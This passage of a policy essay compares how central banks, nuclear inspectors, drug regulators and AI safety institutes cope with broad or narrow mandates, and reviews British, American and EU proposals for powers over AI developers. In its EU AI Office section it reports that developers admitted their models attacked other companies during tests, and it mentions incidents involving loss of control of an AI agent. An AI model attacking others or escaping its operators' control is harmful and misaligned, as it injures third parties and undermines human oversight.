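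After the crisis, central banks received two kinds of duties for financial stability. One was macroprudential policy, which protects the financial system as a whole, for example by making banks hold more capital during a boom. The other was supervising individual banks, which the ECB took on in 2014. Issing warned in 2017 that a supervisor risks its reputation whenever a bank gets into trouble. Bankers know this, and know that the ECB has the means to support them, so they may take larger risks because they expect a rescue.

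Orphanides described how such a duty could damage the original one. Suppose a central bank keeps weak banks alive with cheap loans while they rebuild their finances. Inflation rises before they have recovered, and the government will not pay to rescue them or close them in an orderly way. The central bank must either keep interest rates too low and accept more inflation, or raise them and risk a series of bank failures. If it were responsible only for inflation, the decision would be easier, although the bank failures could still harm the economy.

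The euro crisis put the ECB in a harder position than other central banks. It first bought government bonds in May 2010 and intervened again in August 2011. That December it offered banks three-year loans, and in September 2012 it announced Outright Monetary Transactions, a programme that allowed potentially unlimited purchases of bonds issued by countries that accepted conditions on their policies. The announcements calmed financial markets, but they also gave governments a chance to put off difficult reforms. Bean, who defended the ECB's intervention, agreed that governments had slowed down after each major initiative.

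By then, observers were calling the ECB the "only game in town". Issing explained how such a position reinforces itself. When the central bank steps in, it lowers governments' borrowing costs, so they feel less pressure to act and people look to the bank again.

### What the added goals cost

Orphanides found that central banks could not measure full employment well enough to aim at it. The output gap is the difference between an economy's actual output and its potential output, the level it can sustain. If the gap is negative, the economy has room to grow. Every spring from 1999 to 2013, the International Monetary Fund estimated that the euro area had a negative gap. By 2013 it had revised almost half of those estimates to positive. A central bank that relied on the early estimates would often have stimulated an economy that was already overheating.

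He also doubted that interest rates were the main influence on jobs. After the crisis, output followed similar paths in the four large economies he compared, but unemployment did not. He attributed much of the unemployment in Spain and Greece to governments' failure to reform labour markets before the crisis, a failure that a central bank could not correct.

Public debt is a separate threat to a central bank's independence. When the bank holds interest rates near zero and buys government bonds, the government can borrow cheaply and has a strong incentive to keep those policies in place. Economists call it fiscal dominance when the government's finances determine monetary policy. The central bank may still be independent in law, but as Issing observed, it has given up its independence in practice.

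Issing also distinguished the ordinary side effects of monetary policy from deliberate favours. Any change in interest rates helps some people and hurts others. But a central bank that offers cheap credit to a particular industry or social group has chosen who benefits. Issing thought that only politicians who answer to voters should make such choices.

In 2021 Issing applied this reasoning to the Fed and the ECB. The Fed's chair, Jerome Powell, had pointed to record low unemployment among Black and Hispanic Americans during the long expansion before the pandemic. Issing noted that these groups would be the first to lose their jobs when the Fed raised rates to control inflation. By accepting responsibility for how jobs were distributed, the Fed had exposed itself to blame for an effect it could not avoid. The ECB's climate plan had a similar flaw. Raising carbon taxes also raises prices,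 and if this pushed inflation above 2 per cent, the ECB would have to tighten monetary policy in response to a sensible climate measure. Issing was astonished that the bank had not said how it would deal with this. He also feared that governments would use the central bank's climate work as an excuse to do less themselves.

Issing expected a central bank's independence to suffer if it took on tasks outside its core mandate, whether it failed or succeeded at them. He thought failure would disappoint people, and success would eventually lead voters and politicians to object to an unelected body doing a politician's job. This reasoning can support his argument about legitimacy, but it is hard to test as a prediction because he expects the same result in both cases.

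In *Commanding Heights*, Kevin Warsh (2025), a Fed governor from 2006 to 2011, made the American version of the case, accusing the Fed of acting like a "general-purpose agency of government" instead of a narrow central bank. He had supported its bond purchases during the 2008 crisis and still did. But he disagreed with the second round, announced in 2010, when he believed growth had returned and the financial system was stable. He resigned soon afterwards. By 2025 the Fed's balance sheet had reached about $7 trillion, nearly ten times its size when he joined. In his view, members of Congress had found it easier to spend because they knew the Fed would hold down the cost of borrowing.

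Warsh also criticised the Fed for taking positions on social questions. It joined an international network of central banks concerned with climate change in late 2020 and left in January 2025, after the political mood in Washington changed. This reversal is some of his best evidence, since it suggests that the Fed had committed itself to a view that depended on who was in power. He compared the Fed's record of stable prices to "plot armor", the protection that keeps a film's hero alive. Politicians tolerated the Fed's other activities as long as inflation was low, but the Fed lost that protection when prices surged after the pandemic.

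Jon Hilsenrath, who covered the Fed for the *Wall Street Journal* from 2008 to 2016, called this an important critique in *Squaring the accounts of Kevin Warsh* (2025). The critique is weaker as an explanation of the inflation. Warsh said that the Fed's drift "coincided" with its failure on prices and had led it into errors, but inflation also reached about 10 per cent in the euro area, where the law puts price stability first. An advocate of narrow mandates could reply that the ECB had drifted as well, but in that case the treaty's order of priorities had not prevented the drift.

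Warsh would not accept the pandemic or the war in Ukraine as the main explanation of inflation. He said one of the Fed's intellectual errors was the belief that it was a bystander to forces outside its control. As President Trump's choice to lead the Fed, he told senators that inflation is a choice for which the Fed must answer, according to *Inside Kevin Warsh’s opening statement*. Orphanides similarly thought there could be little dispute that whoever controls the supply of money can control the general price level over time. The case for a narrow mandate depends on this belief, because it makes price stability a fair goal to set. The belief is easier to defend over several years than over the months after an energy shock.

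### Tucker's conditions for delegating power

Paul Tucker, another former deputy governor of the Bank of England, turned the lessons of central banking into general rules in his 2018 book *Unelected Power*. He summarised them in *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, published in The Regulatory Review. He did not think expertise was a good enough reason to give an agency independent power, because experts can publish advice and leave the decision to politicians.

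A better reason, he argued, is that politicians have trouble keeping certain promises. A government may promise low inflation and then be tempted to cut interest rates before an election. Workers and businesses can foresee this, so they ask for higher wages and set higher prices, which raises inflation even before the government breaks its promise. Economists call this the time consistency problem. An official with a secure job, whose professional standing depends on keeping inflation low, can make the promise more believable.

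This arrangement depends on people being able to see whether the official has kept the promise, so Tucker insisted on an objective that is "clear and monitorable". If legislators give an agency several vague goals of equal rank, it can usually point to one it has met, and concern for their reputation no longer gives its officials a reason to pursue any particular goal.

The book has seven conditions for making an agency independent of day-to-day politics, which Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprinted:

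- Legislators can specify the goal.
- Society's preferences on the matter are fairly stable and concern a major social cost.
- The government would otherwise have trouble committing itself credibly to a settled policy.
- There is good reason to expect the agency's instruments to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them.
- The agency will not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, about society's values or about the balance of political power.
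- The legislature is able to oversee both the agency's conduct and the policy as a whole.
- Society can give the agency's leaders enough prestige to hold them to the goal.

Tucker allowed an agency more than one mission only if the missions were closely connected, each met the seven conditions, and combining them produced materially better results. Within each mission, the goals must follow a strict order, so that the second counts only when the first is secure. A separate committee should be responsible for each mission, and a few members should sit on every committee.

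Tucker thought that many independent regulators failed to meet these conditions, and that environmental policy in the United States was too divisive for an independent agency. Money and Banking, an economics blog, applied the conditions to the Fed and found that its work on inflation came much closer to meeting them than its work on financial stability. Congress had never said how much stability it wanted, and much of the information needed to judge the Fed's success was confidential to individual banks. The bloggers still concluded that the Fed should stay independent in both areas, because politicians are tempted to tolerate financial booms as well as inflation. People who accept Tucker's conditions can therefore disagree about how much it matters when an institution falls short of one.

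### Why more tasks can mean less effort

Economists had already modelled why a public body might need a clear goal. Tirole (1994), in *The Internal Organization of Government*, observed that public bodies often have several goals, that nobody has specified how much each one matters, and that some cannot be measured. Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (1999), in *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part I*, studied people who work hard because their future careers depend on what others think of their ability. The companion paper, *The Economics of Career Concerns, Part II*, applied this idea to government agencies and concluded that having several missions weakens officials' incentives.

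A simplified example shows the reasoning. Suppose the head of an agency has one task. The result, *y*, is the sum of the head's talent (*θ*), effort (*a*) and luck (*ε*):

*y* = *θ* + *a* + *ε*

Nobody knows the head's talent in advance, and outsiders see only the result. They have a fair idea of how much effort to expect, so when the result is better than expected, they put it down partly to talent and partly to luck. Let *V* be the variance of talent, which measures how much talent differs from one official to another, and *N* the variance of luck. If talent and luck are independent and follow normal distributions, each extra point in the result raises the outsiders' estimate of the head's talent by

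*V* / (*V* + *N*)

An extra unit of effort adds one point to the result, so this fraction is also the gain in reputation from that unit. The head will keep adding effort until the burden of another unit outweighs that gain.

Now suppose the agency has *n* tasks. Each one draws on the same talent but has its own luck, and the head has a single supply of effort to divide among them. Outsiders judge the head on all the results together, and an extra point in any one of them raises their estimate by only

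*V* / (*nV* + *N*)

If talent and luck vary equally, the gain from a unit of effort is one-half with one task, one-third with two and one-fifth with four, so the head makes less effort in total as tasks are added. With more tasks, outsiders know more about the head's talent because they see more results, but each success changes their opinion less.

The outcome depends on the tasks sharing one supply of effort. If extra work on one task did not make work on the others more tiring or expensive, the head would still put less effort into each task but could do more in total. The model therefore applies best to an agency where the same small group of people must do everything.

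The incentive problem is worse when outsiders are unsure which mission an agency is pursuing, which *Part II* called a "fuzzy" mission. If talent shows only in the work an agency puts effort into, a poor result may mean that its officials are incompetent or that they were working on something else, so outsiders learn little from it. *Part II* also concluded that agencies with several missions receive less autonomy. Issing reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thought central banks would lose their independence because they had entered politics, however much effort their officials made.

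The model leaves out other reasons for working hard. Scientists who care about preventing disasters may not need the promise of a better reputation, and *Part II* itself found that professionalisation can give an agency a sense of mission. The model can explain one disadvantage of adding tasks, but someone still has to weigh it against the benefit, because a second task may be worth having even if the agency does the first a little less well.

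### Narrow mandates for AI testers

Few people have made this case for AI safety institutes at length, but some have made parts of it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, warned in November that the British institute "must avoid overstretching its technical staff", whom they considered its most important asset. They thought it should not become a research funder or lead AI adoption across the public sector. The institute attracts specialists despite paying less than private companies, so it could have trouble replacing any who leave because they spend too little time on technical work.

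In the same article, Cavanaugh and Camilleri also called for the institute to do more by helping to build a British industry of private firms that check AI systems. The institute would develop Inspect, its free testing software, into a common standard for these firms and help decide what the government should require when it hires them. Cavanaugh and Camilleri acknowledged that this went beyond the institute's existing remit and would need a political decision. They noted that putting less emphasis on testing models before release would free staff time. Their proposal would therefore partly replace one task with another, which could protect staff from overload without narrowing the mandate.

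The conservative US magazine *City Journal* argued in *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026) that the Commerce Department's AI centre had the right focus but needed more capacity. Even a short list of tasks can overburden a body with about $10 million a year, so those who want to keep an institute technical may also have to ask for more money.

The argument from central banking applies only partly to AI. Tucker and Issing worried about unelected officials who make decisions that bind everyone. An institute that cannot order a company to do anything lacks that power, and it resembles the expert adviser that Tucker preferred when politicians can safely keep the decision. The concern about overworked staff and unclear goals still applies. In the terms of the 1999 model, ministers made the British institute's mission fuzzier in 2025 by promising protection and growth, which made it harder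 for outsiders to judge the institute by its tests.

A narrower mandate would also make an AI institute answerable mainly for outputs, such as the tests it runs and the faults it finds, whereas a central bank that gives up its extra duties still answers for an outcome, inflation. Outputs are easier to control, but good figures may hide poor choices about what to test, as with the hospital that performs only easy operations. Outsiders could judge those choices only if they saw the results, so a narrower mandate would do little for the American centre's reputation while its assessments remained secret.

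### When someone has to act

In 2008 and 2012 central banks went well beyond their usual work and probably prevented something worse, which is awkward for supporters of narrow mandates. Few of them say the banks should have stood aside. Warsh still defends the emergency measures of 2008, and Orphanides conceded that the ECB might be the only institution with the power to prevent a collapse of the euro. Warsh argues that a central bank may do more in a crisis if it withdraws afterwards, as he believes the Fed largely did for many decades. The Fed did not withdraw after 2008, so the decision that an emergency is over cannot be left to the judgement of central bankers and somebody else has to make it.

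Tucker proposed that an agency should publish plans for extraordinary measures before it needs them. It should also try to consult elected representatives before it uses its legal powers in ways that legislators never imagined, and only the legislature or the elected government should be able to extend those powers. In *Tucker, Paul*, a review of Tucker's book, Baltensperger (2019) still found it a "very subtle and difficult issue" what an agency should do when it reaches the edge of its mandate and could help contain a crisis. In the euro area, for example, all member states must agree to change the treaty that governs the ECB, which would be very hard to arrange during a financial panic.

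Defenders of the ECB denied that it had exceeded its mandate. They described its bond purchases as a way to improve the transmission of monetary policy, the process by which the central bank's decisions reach borrowers across the euro area. Mervyn King, a former governor of the Bank of England whom Issing quoted, dismissed this as "fancy language" for a transfer from countries with sound public finances to countries without them. When critics said the ECB was relieving governments of the need to reform, it replied that it had no mandate to "punish" them. Issing asked whether it had a mandate to suppress the market reactions that would have warned of their problems.

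Both sides argued from the same narrow mandate. Stable prices in the euro area require a currency that survives and banks that can lend, and the ECB has argued that climate change can also affect prices. A central bank with one goal can therefore justify a wide range of actions as necessary to reach it. The ECB's treaty clearly puts price stability first, yet Issing considered the bank an extreme case of overburdening. Officials can use a ranking of goals to choose between them when they conflict, but the ranking does not determine how far they should go in pursuing the first.

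Bean agreed that monetary policy was overburdened but thought that Orphanides had defined the job of a central bank too narrowly. In his view, its defining role was to lend to sound banks that had run short of cash. Another body could set interest rates, but only the central bank could provide this lending. He wanted elected politicians to approve any lending that put significant public money at risk and to cover the losses. He also warned central bankers against treating unemployment as entirely someone else's problem. They could not change its long-run average, but ignoring it could endanger their independence, as taking on too much could. They would risk losing democratic legitimacy, and politicians might then restrict their power over interest rates.

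Issing's concession about financial stability also implies a limit to what a narrow mandate can achieve. If a central bank loses reputation over a financial crisis almost regardless of its legal duties, legislators cannot protect it by deleting those duties. Doing so would reduce operational overburdening but leave expectational overburdening largely unchanged. Issing preferred to keep price stability as the single goal and have the central bank watch for financial risks as part of pursuing it. In 2016 the BIS went further. It wanted central banks to take account of financial conditions in good times as well as bad, and to accept persistent departures from their inflation targets where necessary. In the same chapter, it complained that monetary policy had been "overburdened for far too long". The BIS's two positions are compatible if other authorities take over reviving growth, but central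 banks would still have a broader job than the one New Zealand gave its bank.

An AI institute with a purely technical mandate could face the same difficulty. Suppose its testers find a dangerous fault in a model and the developer refuses to correct it. The institute would have done its job by reporting the fault to ministers. But if no other public body had the power to respond, ministers would probably turn to the institute for a solution because it understood the problem best, much as European governments relied on the ECB.

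## The case for powers that match expectations

If ministers are likely to turn to an AI institute in an emergency, they could give it powers to act before one happens. Supporters want a public body to be able to demand access to a model, require the developer to correct a fault, and delay or stop a release. Access helps the body learn about the model. The other two powers let it change the outcome, which makes it fairer to hold the body responsible when something goes wrong. Nuclear inspectors gained wider powers after a public failure, and their history gives some idea of what such powers can achieve.

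### What the nuclear inspectors missed

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not use civilian nuclear programmes to make weapons. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to inspections. Each state declares its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. Inspectors then measure the uranium and plutonium, compare the results with the state's accounts, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. The agreements covered all of a state's nuclear material, but until the 1990s inspectors mostly visited sites the state had declared.

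Iraq took advantage of this. Inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, its main nuclear research centre, and found the declared fuel in place. During the 1980s, Iraq was also secretly trying to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly in other buildings at the same centre. The IAEA learned the extent of the programme only after the Gulf War, when the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider rights in Iraq than they had elsewhere. Their earlier reports on the declared material had been correct, but they had missed the weapons programme that most people would have expected them to find.

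The agency's Board of Governors, which represents member states, responded in 1992 by confirming that the IAEA could ask for special inspections of undeclared sites. When the agency asked North Korea for one in 1993, the government refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. In May 1997 the board also approved the Additional Protocol, which a state can adopt on top of its existing agreement. The state must then report on its uranium mines, its research into nuclear fuel, and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice but sometimes with only two, and can take samples to check for traces of secret work.

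The IAEA still cannot make a state accept the protocol. Iran began to apply it in 2003, stopped in 2006, resumed in 2016 and stopped again in 2021. Inspectors also cannot force their way into a building or order a state to stop enriching uranium. The board can report a state to the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. Inspectors have better information than in the 1980s, but governments decide what to do with it. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002 and tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. In March 2003 the IAEA told the council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme in Iraq, and the United States and its allies invaded later that month.

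The inspectors failed in Iraq because they did not know enough, so the case supports a right of access more clearly than a power to punish or prohibit. AI testers have a similar weakness when companies choose which models to show them. They can also miss models that a company uses internally but has not released, including any that help build their successors. A national government has an advantage over the IAEA because it can pass a law that binds the companies in its jurisdiction, whereas the IAEA needs each state's consent.

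### Proposals in Britain

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that develop the most powerful AI models. LabourList pointed out in December 2025 that the government had not yet introduced a bill to do this.

The UK government had started to draft an AI bill. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024) cites press reports from that year suggesting that the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments legally binding and turn the AI Safety Institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Sixteen companies had made such commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, promising to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to decide in advance what they would do if a model exceeded them.

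The Tony Blair Institute wanted the AI institute to have a basis in statute but not to become a regulator, because it thought companies would cooperate less readily with a body that could punish them. It compared the AI institute to the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data and is independent by law, while a separate Information Commissioner has the power to enforce the rules. It also warned that the government had intended to make an earlier advisory body, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, independent but never did, which made the centre less effective. The proposal would have protected the AI institute from ministers without giving it any power over developers.

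In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for much more. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right of access to models, of compulsory incident reports and of any power to halt deployment. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but MPs also heard that companies set different safety thresholds and judged for themselves whether they had met them.

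The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and for a new regulator, separate from the institute. The regulator could require independent checks of companies' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody could control, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, and the institute would advise them on the evidence. The committee's proposal would therefore match the government's powers to public expectations while leaving the institute's powers much as they were.

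The government can reject these recommendations. Twelve days after the committee published them, Burnham said that independent experts should be able to check how developers manage risks (10 Downing Street, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*), but he did not propose a law to require it.

But ministers were adding a limited power to a bill already before Parliament. On 12 October the AI minister, Narayan, told MPs that the government could not "rely solely on the companies" to assess and manage the risks of their own technology (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). He said it would consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services, could help. A week later the government tabled an amendment on AI, with detailed rules and a consultation to follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

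Readers of the amendment disagreed about how much it would allow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, thought it would give the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and penalise those that refused. An AI developer could be covered because an energy company or data centre used its model. But Miller, in *Cyber security*, described a clause that let the government gather information after an incident caused by a loss of oversight or control of an AI agent. Miller runs a security business and wanted it to be stronger. In the Commons debate in late November, the minister could not immediately give an example of an incident the clause would cover.

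Both readings may be partly right, because a broad clause can leave the important limits to later regulations. Under either reading, the amendment concerns cybersecurity and would not create a general right to test every advanced model before release. On 1 December, IT Pro still described the bill as upcoming.

### Proposals in the United States

The bill that had advanced furthest in Congress by July 2026 would do the least to change the American centre's powers. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House science committee considered in late June, would write the centre's existing functions into law, so an administration could not easily ignore them. The centre still could not demand a model or stop a release. The bill would also raise its funding to $20 million, the most that a procedural rule allowed, and order a study of whether the centre needed more authority and a different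 place within the government. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let the centre do something similar to its current work, "maybe a little bit better".

The draft Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would authorise $100 million. It would move the centre out of the standards agency but keep it in the Commerce Department, and would have it license the private organisations that audit AI developers. Companies would have to hire a licensed auditor but would not have to follow its recommendations. As of July, the sponsors had not introduced the draft as a bill. Most Democrats objected to a section that would have overridden state AI laws, so the sponsors were trying to pass other parts separately. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January 2027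 will lapse.

On 24 September, Democratic senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, and companies could face civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. At the maximum rate, a single violation that continued for a year could cost a company about $91 million.

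*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes in more detail how a power to stop a model could work. Its rules would apply only to developers that have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations. Government examiners would check whether each developer followed its published safety plan and whether the plan met federal standards. Specialists would oversee each company continuously, as the Federal Reserve's supervisors do with the largest banks. The rules would also cover models used only inside a company.

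Under ARI's plan, a few senior officials could order a company to stop developing or using a model, correct a fault, or withdraw a model already on sale. Technical staff would advise on an order but not issue it. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. To get an extension, the government would need substantial evidence that severe harm was present or imminent. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

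Licensing would go further by requiring companies to get permission before selling a model or, in some versions, training one. Congress has not created a licensing agency, though Altman suggested one to the Senate in May 2023 and Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included one in an outline for legislation that September.

The AI Now Institute studied how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medicines and concluded that the agency's power depends on its control of entry to the market, since a company cannot sell a medicine without approval. Fines are a weaker threat to very large technology companies, which can treat them as a cost of business. The FDA can also ban people and companies from the industry for misconduct.

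AI has no equally obvious point at which to require approval. A drug company has to market a medicine to doctors, but many businesses build AI for their own use or adapt someone else's model. A licence requirement for every company that develops AI internally would apply to Walmart. American courts could also limit a new agency's powers. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. The AI Now Institute therefore advised Congress to state an AI agency's powers explicitly.

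### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, already has many of the powers that British and American reformers want. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models. It can evaluate a model, restrict its access to the European market and fine its provider (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

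The AI Office usually starts by asking a company for the documents it needs to judge whether the company has complied, and it can fine the company for misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. A company does not need the office's approval before releasing a model, so the system differs from the FDA's.

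The office sent its first requests within about a month of gaining these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, Mondaq gives 29 August and Mills gives 1 September. One set concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. In October the Swiss news site cash.ch named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Both had admitted that their models had attacked other companies during tests.

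The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. By early December it had not publicly fined a developer or restricted a model under the new powers. Four months is a short time for a regulator that must gather evidence and let companies respond, so this is weak evidence about how willing it will be to act.

The AI Office's capacity is a more immediate concern. The unit that evaluates advanced models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, though the Office as a whole is larger. The British institute needs companies' permission to test their models, but it had more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan. Europe's strong powers to evaluate models are of limited use without enough people to carry out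 the evaluations and defend the results against a company's own experts.

The office's duties are also growing. On 2 December the EU began to enforce a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the office shares responsibility for this with national authorities. Legislators can therefore overburden a body by giving it enforcement work faster than it can hire.

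New powers can raise expectations too. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said in October that a company that considers its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Her listeners could direct that demand only at the company before August, but now they can also ask why the Commission does not restrict the system.

### Why a gatekeeper may be too cautious

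The main objection to stronger powers is that they can make a regulator too cautious, and the FDA is the standard example. A regulator has more to fear from approving a harmful product than from delaying a good one. People can identify the victims of a harmful product and the official who approved it, but those who would have benefited from a delayed product often never learn that the delay affected them.

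The FDA gained its powers largely in response to disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine containing a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 Americans, and the next year Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide without better evidence. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, and Kelsey became a national hero. In 1962 Congress required companies to prove that new drugs worked and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling them.

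In *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter argued that the FDA's reputation as a protector of the public made it powerful, as much as its formal authority did. Companies would need the agency's approval for their next drug, so they rarely challenged it. Doctors and scientists also accepted its standards of evidence, such as testing drugs in successive phases. Officials had strong reasons to protect this reputation. Withdrawing a drug they had approved meant publicly admitting a mistake, whereas if they asked for another study, they could still approve the drug later.

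A simple calculation shows how uneven blame can change a decision. Suppose a product will produce either a benefit *B* or a harm *H*, and the probability of harm is *p*. Approval is worthwhile on average if

(1 − *p*)*B* > *pH*

If the harm would be four times as large as the benefit, the regulator should approve the product whenever *p* is below 20 per cent. Now suppose officials feel the full blame for the harm but only a quarter of the blame for a lost benefit. They will approve it only if

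(1 − *p*)*B*/4 > *pH*

With the same benefit and harm, they will now reject any product with a probability of harm above about 6 per cent. This includes products with risks between 6 and 20 per cent, even though approving them would do more good than harm on average.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman, a critic of the FDA, estimated that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients had lost more than they gained. Other economists have disputed how much of the fall the law caused. In 1974 Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA, complained that he could find no case of Congress investigating the agency for failing to approve a drug, although it had often held hearings on drugs the agency had approved.

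A regulator that approves a product can also share the blame for the company's mistakes. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its manufacturer, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial linked it to heart attacks and strokes. A Senate committee then questioned the FDA's performance, and an FDA scientist testified that the agency could not protect the country from another Vioxx.

An approver of AI models could be in a worse position than a medicines regulator. A medicine is approved for specific uses, but people can use a general-purpose model for almost anything, so a licensed model could play a part in many kinds of crimes and accidents. If Parliament gave the British institute the power to approve models, the government's 2023 disclaimer of responsibility for releases would no longer be credible.

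The harm caused by caution is harder to estimate for AI than for drugs. Smith cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that companies had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11 per cent in the EU. She attributed the delays to regulation, but Britain had no law on advanced AI models that could explain its 7 per cent. The EU's extra four percentage points are a better starting point for estimating the effect of stricter rules, though companies may also have had other legal or commercial reasons to wait.

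### How supporters answer

Supporters of stronger powers can accept that regulators are sometimes too cautious and still prefer them to developers, who make the decision if no public body can stop a release. A developer earns much of the profit from an early release but bears only part of the harm, so it may be too willing to take risks. Former employees told the Commons business committee about commercial pressures of this kind. In medicine, having to get approval also led companies to run better trials, so patients gained evidence about drugs as well as protection from the worst ones.

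The harm caused by delay can also become visible. In October 1988 AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to new treatments. The agency created quicker routes to approval, and in 1992 Congress began charging drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers, in return for deadlines. Carpenter found in earlier work that the FDA approved drugs faster when patients' groups were well organised and the disease received more press coverage. AI companies have a great deal of money and direct access to ministers and presidents, so they would complain about every delay by an AI regulator.

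That weakens the prediction of excessive caution, but it creates a risk of too much deference to industry. The AI Now Institute cited an estimate that companies' fees paid for 65 per cent of the FDA's work, and warned that staff may hope for better-paid jobs in the firms they regulate. Deadlines have risks too. In 2008 Carpenter and two colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, although FDA officials disputed their data.

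Legislators can also choose powers that create less pressure to refuse. The FDA must approve a new drug before a company can sell it, so officials can block it by waiting. The EU's AI Office and ARI's proposed emergency officials would have to act to stop a release, and ARI's officials would also have to persuade a judge within a limited time. The objection based on the FDA therefore applies mainly to licensing. Officials at the AI Office or under ARI's plan would still face criticism if they failed to use their powers before an accident, but they would not have approved the model that caused it.

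This design is weak when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who has copied them can keep using the model, so a later order to withdraw it may achieve little. A regulator may therefore need to act before such a model is released, which is the best argument for some form of prior approval.

These powers would not let Britain control development abroad. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee acknowledged that American and Chinese companies outside British jurisdiction develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make access to the British market conditional on testing, and large companies might comply to keep their British customers. But they could also withhold a model from Britain. People there would then lose its benefits and might still be attacked by someone using it elsewhere. Even with every power the committee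 recommended, a British regulator would be held responsible for some risks it could not control.

The American government has more control over the leading developers, and ARI complained that the administration was regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". A law that gave this power to named officials, with published standards and court review, would also limit how they could use it.

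## The case for dividing responsibility among several bodies

A third group of proposals divides the work among several bodies instead of giving more power to one regulator, and holds each body responsible only for its own part. Supporters hope that separate bodies will notice one another's mistakes. Critics worry about who will deal with a problem that no body has been assigned.

### New Zealand's split between managers and ministers

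New Zealand applied this idea to most of its central government. Under the State Sector Act of 1988 and the Public Finance Act of 1989, the head of each department became a chief executive on a fixed-term contract and answered for the department's outputs, while ministers answered for outcomes. The reformers modelled the relationship on a market, with the minister as the buyer of services and the department as the seller.

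According to *The Spirit of Reform* (Schick, 1996), a review commissioned by two of the government's central agencies, each minister and chief executive signed two main agreements. A performance agreement set out what the minister expected of the chief executive. A purchase agreement, added in 1993, listed the outputs the department would supply that year, often with their quantity, quality, timing and cost. Parliament approved money for groups of similar outputs instead of for salaries or travel, so chief executives could decide whom to hire and which offices to rent. They usually reported to the minister every quarter and explained any shortfall.

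The government chose outputs because it could trace them to a particular manager, whereas a chief executive held responsible for infant mortality could always point to other causes.

Allen Schick, an American professor of public policy, found much to praise. He interviewed more than 100 people, and hardly any wanted to return to central control. A welfare office in Auckland aimed to see each client within 10 minutes and settle each claim within a day. Many decisions had previously taken weeks. The Treasury had surveyed four departments and found that one had cut its average cost per output by 10 to 20 per cent in four years. Two had handled much more work with only modest budget increases, and the fourth showed no significant change. The government was also cutting budgets at the time, so the contracts may not explain all the savings. Schick spent only two days visiting local offices and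 relied mostly on senior officials, who had gained freedom under the reforms.

He also found that the system took a lot of work to run. Within three years, the number of separate sums that Parliament approved rose from 56 to 774. Departments' yearly forecasts came to more than 1,500 pages, on top of the budget documents and purchase agreements that covered many of the same outputs.

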